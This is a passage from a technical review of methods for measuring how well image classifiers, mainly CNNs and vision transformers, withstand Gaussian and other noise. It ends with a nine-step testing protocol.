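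Two CNNs can also have nearly the same mCE but differ on noise. Hendrycks and Dietterich tested a Multigrid network and an MSDNet, which both process an image at several scales at once. Both had a clean error of 24.6%, and their mCEs were 73.3 and 73.6, but the Multigrid network did noticeably better on noise. A change can even improve results on noise while making mCE worse. In the 2018 version of their paper, Hendrycks and Dietterich ran a standard denoising algorithm on every image before classification, and ResNet-50's mCE rose from 76.7 to 82.1. They think the algorithm slightly blurred images with other corruptions, and that this outweighed the gains on noise.

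### Drop, share retained and change in rank

Results for a single type of noise still need a summary, and common summaries can lead to different conclusions. The table shows three of them for four ViT-B models with 224-pixel input from the survey by Kim and colleagues.

| Pre-training and patch size | Clean → noisy accuracy | Drop (points) | Share retained | Places gained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, 32 | 74.9 → 58.4 | 16.5 | 78.0% | 506 |
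| ImageNet, 16 | 79.2 → 62.2 | 16.9 | 78.5% | 375 |
| ImageNet-21k, 32 | 80.7 → 65.3 | 15.4 | 80.9% | 327 |
| ImageNet-21k, 16 | 84.5 → 71.2 | 13.3 | 84.3% | 65 |

The model in the first row has a smaller drop in accuracy than the model in the second row, but it also retains a smaller share of its clean accuracy. The number of places gained depends heavily on a model's starting rank, and ranking the four models by it reverses their order by noisy accuracy. Publishing the clean and noisy accuracies lets readers calculate both the drop and the share retained.

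The share of accuracy retained under noise needs to be corrected for chance when there are few classes. In Athreya and Rosen's test on ten classes, salt-and-pepper noise reduced ResNet-50's accuracy from 89.5% to 10.0%, which is what a network that always gave the same label would score. Subtracting 10 percentage points from both accuracies lowers the share retained from 11% to zero.

A test can also report how much noise a network tolerates. Rusak and colleagues report a median perturbation size, which doesn't depend on a choice of severities. A similar measure is the σ at which accuracy falls to half its clean value, which is about 0.29 for ResNet-50 when interpolated from Kotyan and colleagues' results. A single threshold can't show whether the more accurate of two networks is different at another noise level, so it should be reported alongside the accuracies at all tested levels.

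### How the testers made the noisy images

Three papers give very different accuracies for ResNet-50 under Gaussian noise, averaged over nominally the same five ImageNet-C severities. Hendrycks and Dietterich's corruption error corresponds to 29%, Yin and colleagues found 45%, and Kotyan and colleagues' results average 52%. The three networks' clean accuracies are within 0.1 percentage points of one another. For comparison, the nine networks in Paul and Chen's study, all tested on the same images, ranged from 23.3% to 39.1% under the strongest Gaussian noise. Comparing a CNN result from one paper with a ViT result from another therefore tells us very little about the two designs.

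The file format probably explains part of the difference. *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise* (2019) reports that the released ImageNet-C files are significantly harder than the same corruptions applied in memory, apparently because of JPEG compression. *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (2020) therefore lists in-memory and on-disk results for noise separately. CIFAR-10-C avoids this problem because its files are uncompressed arrays.

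When two networks have different input sizes, adding the noise after resizing favours the one with the larger input. A 384-pixel network gets 2.9 times as many independent noise values as a 224-pixel network for the same scene, so averaging over the same part of the scene leaves noise that is 1.7 times weaker. Most of this advantage disappears if the tester adds the noise to the original photograph.

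Clipping makes noise weaker than its nominal σ. At σ = 0.38, the standard deviation after clipping is about 0.32 on a mid-grey pixel and 0.22 on a black one. Without clipping, the noise is stronger and doesn't change the average brightness, so tests with and without clipping measure different things.

When noise is added after normalisation, its strength in pixel terms depends on how each network scales its input. A σ of 0.1 corresponds to pixel noise of 0.05 for a ViT that divides its input by 0.5, but only 0.023 for a ResNet that divides by about 0.23, so the ViT gets nearly five times the noise power. Noise types with the same severity label can also differ in strength, as with Athreya and Rosen's salt-and-pepper noise, so a comparison of types should match the mean squared change in the pixels after clipping.

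### Images, noise draws and training runs

Testers can reduce random error by using more images or by adding several noise patterns to each image. If a network labels image i correctly with probability pᵢ over random noise patterns, then with n images and k patterns per image, the measured accuracy has variance

[Var(pᵢ) + (average of pᵢ(1 − pᵢ))/k] / n.

Suppose a network always classifies 50% of images correctly, always misclassifies 30%, and classifies the other 20% correctly under half of the noise patterns. With 200 images and one noise pattern per image, the standard error of the measured accuracy is 3.5 percentage points. Using five patterns per image reduces it only to 3.2, while using 1,000 images with one pattern each reduces it to 1.5, because extra patterns don't reduce the error from sampling unusually easy or hard images.

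Testing both networks on the same noisy images also makes the comparison more precise. If exactly one of the two networks is right on 20% of 1,000 images, the standard error of the difference in accuracy is at most 1.4 percentage points. With a separate set of 1,000 images for each network, it would be about 2.2 points at accuracies near 60%.

Neither step accounts for differences between training runs. Mintun, Kirillov and Xie (2021), in *On Interaction Between Augmentations and Corruptions in Natural Corruption Robustness*, trained the same CNN ten times on CIFAR-10 with the same settings. The standard deviation between runs was only 0.5 points for the average error over ten new corruptions, but 5.1 points for the error on one of them, blue noise. One CNN checkpoint and one ViT checkpoint could therefore differ by several points on a single type of noise because of chance in training.

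### Noise seen during training

Hendrycks and Dietterich ask researchers to state whether they trained on the test corruptions, and they discourage the practice. They allow training on other distortions, including uniform noise, which leaves a large loophole. A ResNet stem filter computes a weighted sum of 147 values, and a weighted sum of that many uniform random numbers is usually close to Gaussian, so the rest of the network receives nearly the same noise in either case.

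Rusak and colleagues' results show how much training on noise can change a comparison. They trained two CNNs with their noise generator and reported average accuracy on ImageNet-C, both including and excluding its three kinds of noise. The last column is calculated from the other two.

| Network | All 15 corruptions | 12 without noise | 3 kinds of noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 39.2 → 51.1 | 42.3 → 47.7 | 27 → 65 |
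| DenseNet-121 | 42.1 → 50.3 | 44.0 → 46.8 | 35 → 64 |

Before training on noise, DenseNet-121 led ResNet-50 by about eight points on noisy images, but afterwards they were level. Both networks are CNNs, so we can't assume that a gap between a CNN and a ViT would close in the same way. Still, anyone comparing architectures needs to report what noise each network was trained on. The gain from noise training was much smaller on the other 12 corruptions, at 5.4 points for ResNet-50 and 2.8 for DenseNet-121.

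### What do representation measures add to accuracy?

The separation ratio, cluster purity and k* all require the true class of every image. Anyone with those labels can also measure accuracy, so these quantities are useful mainly for explaining a result. For example, they can show that noise has weakened a class whose images are all still classified correctly, as Kotyan and colleagues found for airplanes. Together with a repair such as re-centring, they can help distinguish displaced class information from destroyed information.

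Replacing true labels with the network's own predictions can make classes look well separated when they are not. Suppose each vector is a single number drawn from a standard normal distribution, unrelated to the true class. The true separation ratio is then 0. If the network predicts "beagle" for positive numbers and "teapot" for negative ones, the predicted classes have means of ±0.80, a between-class variance of 0.64 and a within-class variance of 0.36, which gives a ratio of 1.75. The ratio is high only because the predictions divide the numbers by sign.

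Small samples also inflate the ratio. A class mean calculated from n images has a random error with variance W/n, which adds to the measured between-class variance. With many classes, the measured ratio is roughly

(R + 1/n)/(1 − 1/n).

If the true ratio is 0.05, the estimate is about 0.11 with 20 images per class and 0.07 with 50. The error is worst under strong noise, where R is small, so it can make a collapse look milder than it is.

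Some measures need no labels, such as the total variance, the shift in the overall mean, and the flip probability, which is the share of noisy copies whose predicted label differs from the clean image's. Flip probability can worsen while accuracy improves. Hendrycks and Dietterich found that adding BatchNorm to VGG-19, a CNN, made it more accurate on corrupted images but made its predictions less stable under small perturbations. A low flip probability isn't enough on its own, because a network that gives every image the same label has a flip probability of zero.

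### Predicting robustness from clean images

A measure taken on clean images that predicted robustness would be more useful, since it would warn of failure before anyone collected noisy data. In *Diagnosing Generalization Failures from Representational Geometry Markers*, Chou, Kirsanov and colleagues (2026) looked for such predictors in final representations. They trained several CNN designs on CIFAR-10, varying the learning rate, weight decay, optimiser and random seed. All the networks reached at least 99% training accuracy and 88% to 95% test accuracy.

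Their main markers come from a theory of how easily a linear boundary can separate classes. Imagine projecting the vectors onto fewer and fewer random directions. Let N be the smallest number of directions that still gives at least an even chance of separating the classes. The theory gives

N = P·D / [Ψ(1 + 1/r²)],

where P is the number of classes and r is the scatter of a class relative to its centre. The effective dimension D is roughly the number of directions that the scatter covers, with more weight on vectors near the boundary. The utility Ψ, between 0 and 1, is low when a class has contracted without becoming much easier to separate. With P = 2, D = 10, Ψ = 0.9 and r = 1, N is about 11. Halving r lowers it to 4.4. Calculating the markers requires class labels, but only for clean images.

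Chou and colleagues used the markers to predict how well a network's features would transfer to new classes. They froze each network and trained a new last layer on a different set of classes. Networks with a higher D and Ψ did better, even when accuracy on the original classes was nearly the same. They then applied this rule to pretrained ImageNet networks available with two sets of weights, to predict which set would transfer better. The rule was right in 92 of 126 comparisons (73%). Picking the set with higher ImageNet accuracy was right in only 37% of cases.

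The rule worked much better for CNNs than for ViTs. Of the 126 comparisons, it got 80 of 99 right for the 11 CNNs and 12 of 27 right for the three ViTs. Only three ViTs were tested, and their two sets of weights were also trained differently, one by training only the last layer on ImageNet and the other by training the whole network. Still, the markers would need more testing before anyone used them to compare a CNN with a ViT.

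The link did not hold for corrupted images. Chou and colleagues tested the CIFAR-10 networks on CIFAR-10-C, including a Gaussian noise test with five CNN designs. For corruptions, clean test accuracy was the strongest predictor, though it was not always reliable. The geometric patterns also varied with the type of corruption.

This failure is expected because clean vectors contain no information about how strongly a network responds to noise. In the linear network described earlier, the fall in the separation ratio also depends on S, the sum of the squared entries of the network's matrix. Two networks can have the same B and W on clean images but very different values of S. Measuring S, or its equivalent in a nonlinear network, requires adding at least a little noise.

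### From Gaussian noise to other corruptions

Mintun and colleagues studied when robustness to one kind of damage carries over to another. They described each image transformation t by the average change it makes to a CNN's final representations,

f(t) = average over images of [z(t(x)) − z(x)],

which is the shared shift that earlier sections discussed. They then trained CNNs with 512 combinations of ordinary training transformations, such as rotations and colour changes. For each combination, they measured the distance from a test corruption's average shift to the nearest of 100,000 sampled training transformations.

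They used the nearest transformation because a network needs only a few relevant examples. When they trained on a mixture of impulse noise and motion blur, the error on impulse noise stayed low until almost none of the training images contained that noise.

Shorter distances correlated with lower error for most corruptions. The rank correlation was 0.76 for Gaussian noise, 0.83 for shot noise and 0.90 for impulse noise, but only 0.33 for JPEG compression and 0.27 for brightness.

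Mintun and colleagues also built a test set of ten corruptions that were as different as possible from those in ImageNet-C and about equally hard for an ordinary ResNet-50. The table gives the percentage accuracy of ResNet-50 under different training methods. AugMix combines ordinary transformations and contains no noise, while Patch Gaussian adds Gaussian noise to square image patches.

| Training | ImageNet-C | Dissimilar corruptions | Blue noise | Brown noise | Plasma noise |
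|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 41.9 | 42.3 | 31.4 | 62.5 | 28.3 |
| AugMix | 50.8 | 47.6 | 56.8 | 61.2 | 27.8 |
| Patch Gaussian | 50.7 | 43.4 | 39.7 | 61.1 | 25.9 |
| Rusak and colleagues' noise generator | 51.2 | 46.1 | 64.2 | 59.0 | 24.5 |

AugMix and Patch Gaussian tie on ImageNet-C, but on the dissimilar corruptions AugMix keeps more than half of its gain, while Patch Gaussian keeps about an eighth. Robustness doesn't carry over even to all types of noise. Training with the noise generator doubles accuracy on blue noise, which has most of its power at high frequencies, but lowers accuracy by 3.5 points on brown noise, which has most of its power at low frequencies. This fits Yin and colleagues' finding that training on Gaussian noise made a CNN worse at handling low-frequency changes.

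Networks that don't rely mainly on augmentation showed no consistent loss on the new set. A small ViT and ResNeSt-50, a modern CNN, scored 55.5% and 55.6% on ImageNet-C, and 58.9% and 58.4% on the dissimilar corruptions. Their near-tie therefore doesn't depend on ImageNet-C's choice of corruptions, but these scores are averages, so the two networks could still differ on Gaussian noise.

### From synthetic noise to real cameras

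Mintun and colleagues note that two earlier studies, one of them *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, disagreed about whether results on synthetic corruptions carry over to real ones. Their own study did not test real-world corruptions, but they suggest that whether results carry over depends on how similar the synthetic and real corruptions are. This would explain the disagreement if the two earlier studies used different image sets.

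On that view, performance on Gaussian noise should predict performance on camera noise only where the two kinds of noise shift the representations in similar ways. One reason to expect differences is that most colour cameras record one colour at each pixel and fill in the other two from neighbouring pixels, which makes nearby noise values similar. If noise repeats over 2 × 2 blocks, a wide average leaves about twice as much noise as it would if the values were independent with the same σ. A network that copes with white noise by averaging would then benefit less from averaging on camera noise.

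A tester could use Mintun and colleagues' distance to check whether Gaussian noise shifts representations much as poor light does. They would photograph the same still scenes in good and poor light, match the photographs' brightness, and compare the average shift in the representations with the shift under Gaussian noise. A small distance would be encouraging but not conclusive, because photographs taken in poor light often differ in brightness and compression too, and the distance predicted error poorly for those two corruptions.

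### A short protocol

1. Report clean accuracy and accuracy at every noise level, separately for each type of noise. ViT-B/32 and BiT R50x3 have nearly equal averages but differ by 12.5 points under Gaussian noise.
2. Add noise to pixel values between 0 and 1, before normalisation. State the image size at that point, clip the result, and avoid lossy compression. ResNet-50's published accuracies range from 29% to 52% under nominally the same noise.
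3. If the networks have different input sizes, test with noise added both before and after resizing. Adding it afterwards favours the larger input.
4. Match different types of noise by the mean squared change they make after clipping. Equal severity labels can correspond to very different noise power.
5. Give every network the same noisy images, and use thousands of images before adding more noise patterns per image. In the example above, 1,000 images with one pattern each halved the error that remained with 200 images and five patterns each.
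6. Train each design several times where possible. Accuracy on blue noise had a standard deviation of 5.1 points between identical training runs.
7. List all noise used in training, and compare the designs both with and without it. Training on noise removed an eight-point gap between two CNNs.
8. Calculate separation measures from true labels on noisy images, with at least 50 images per class, and report them next to accuracy. Geometry measured on clean images did not reliably predict robustness to corruption.
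9. Include a low-frequency noise and, for a practical application, labelled photographs from the intended camera. Training that doubled accuracy on blue noise reduced it on brown noise.
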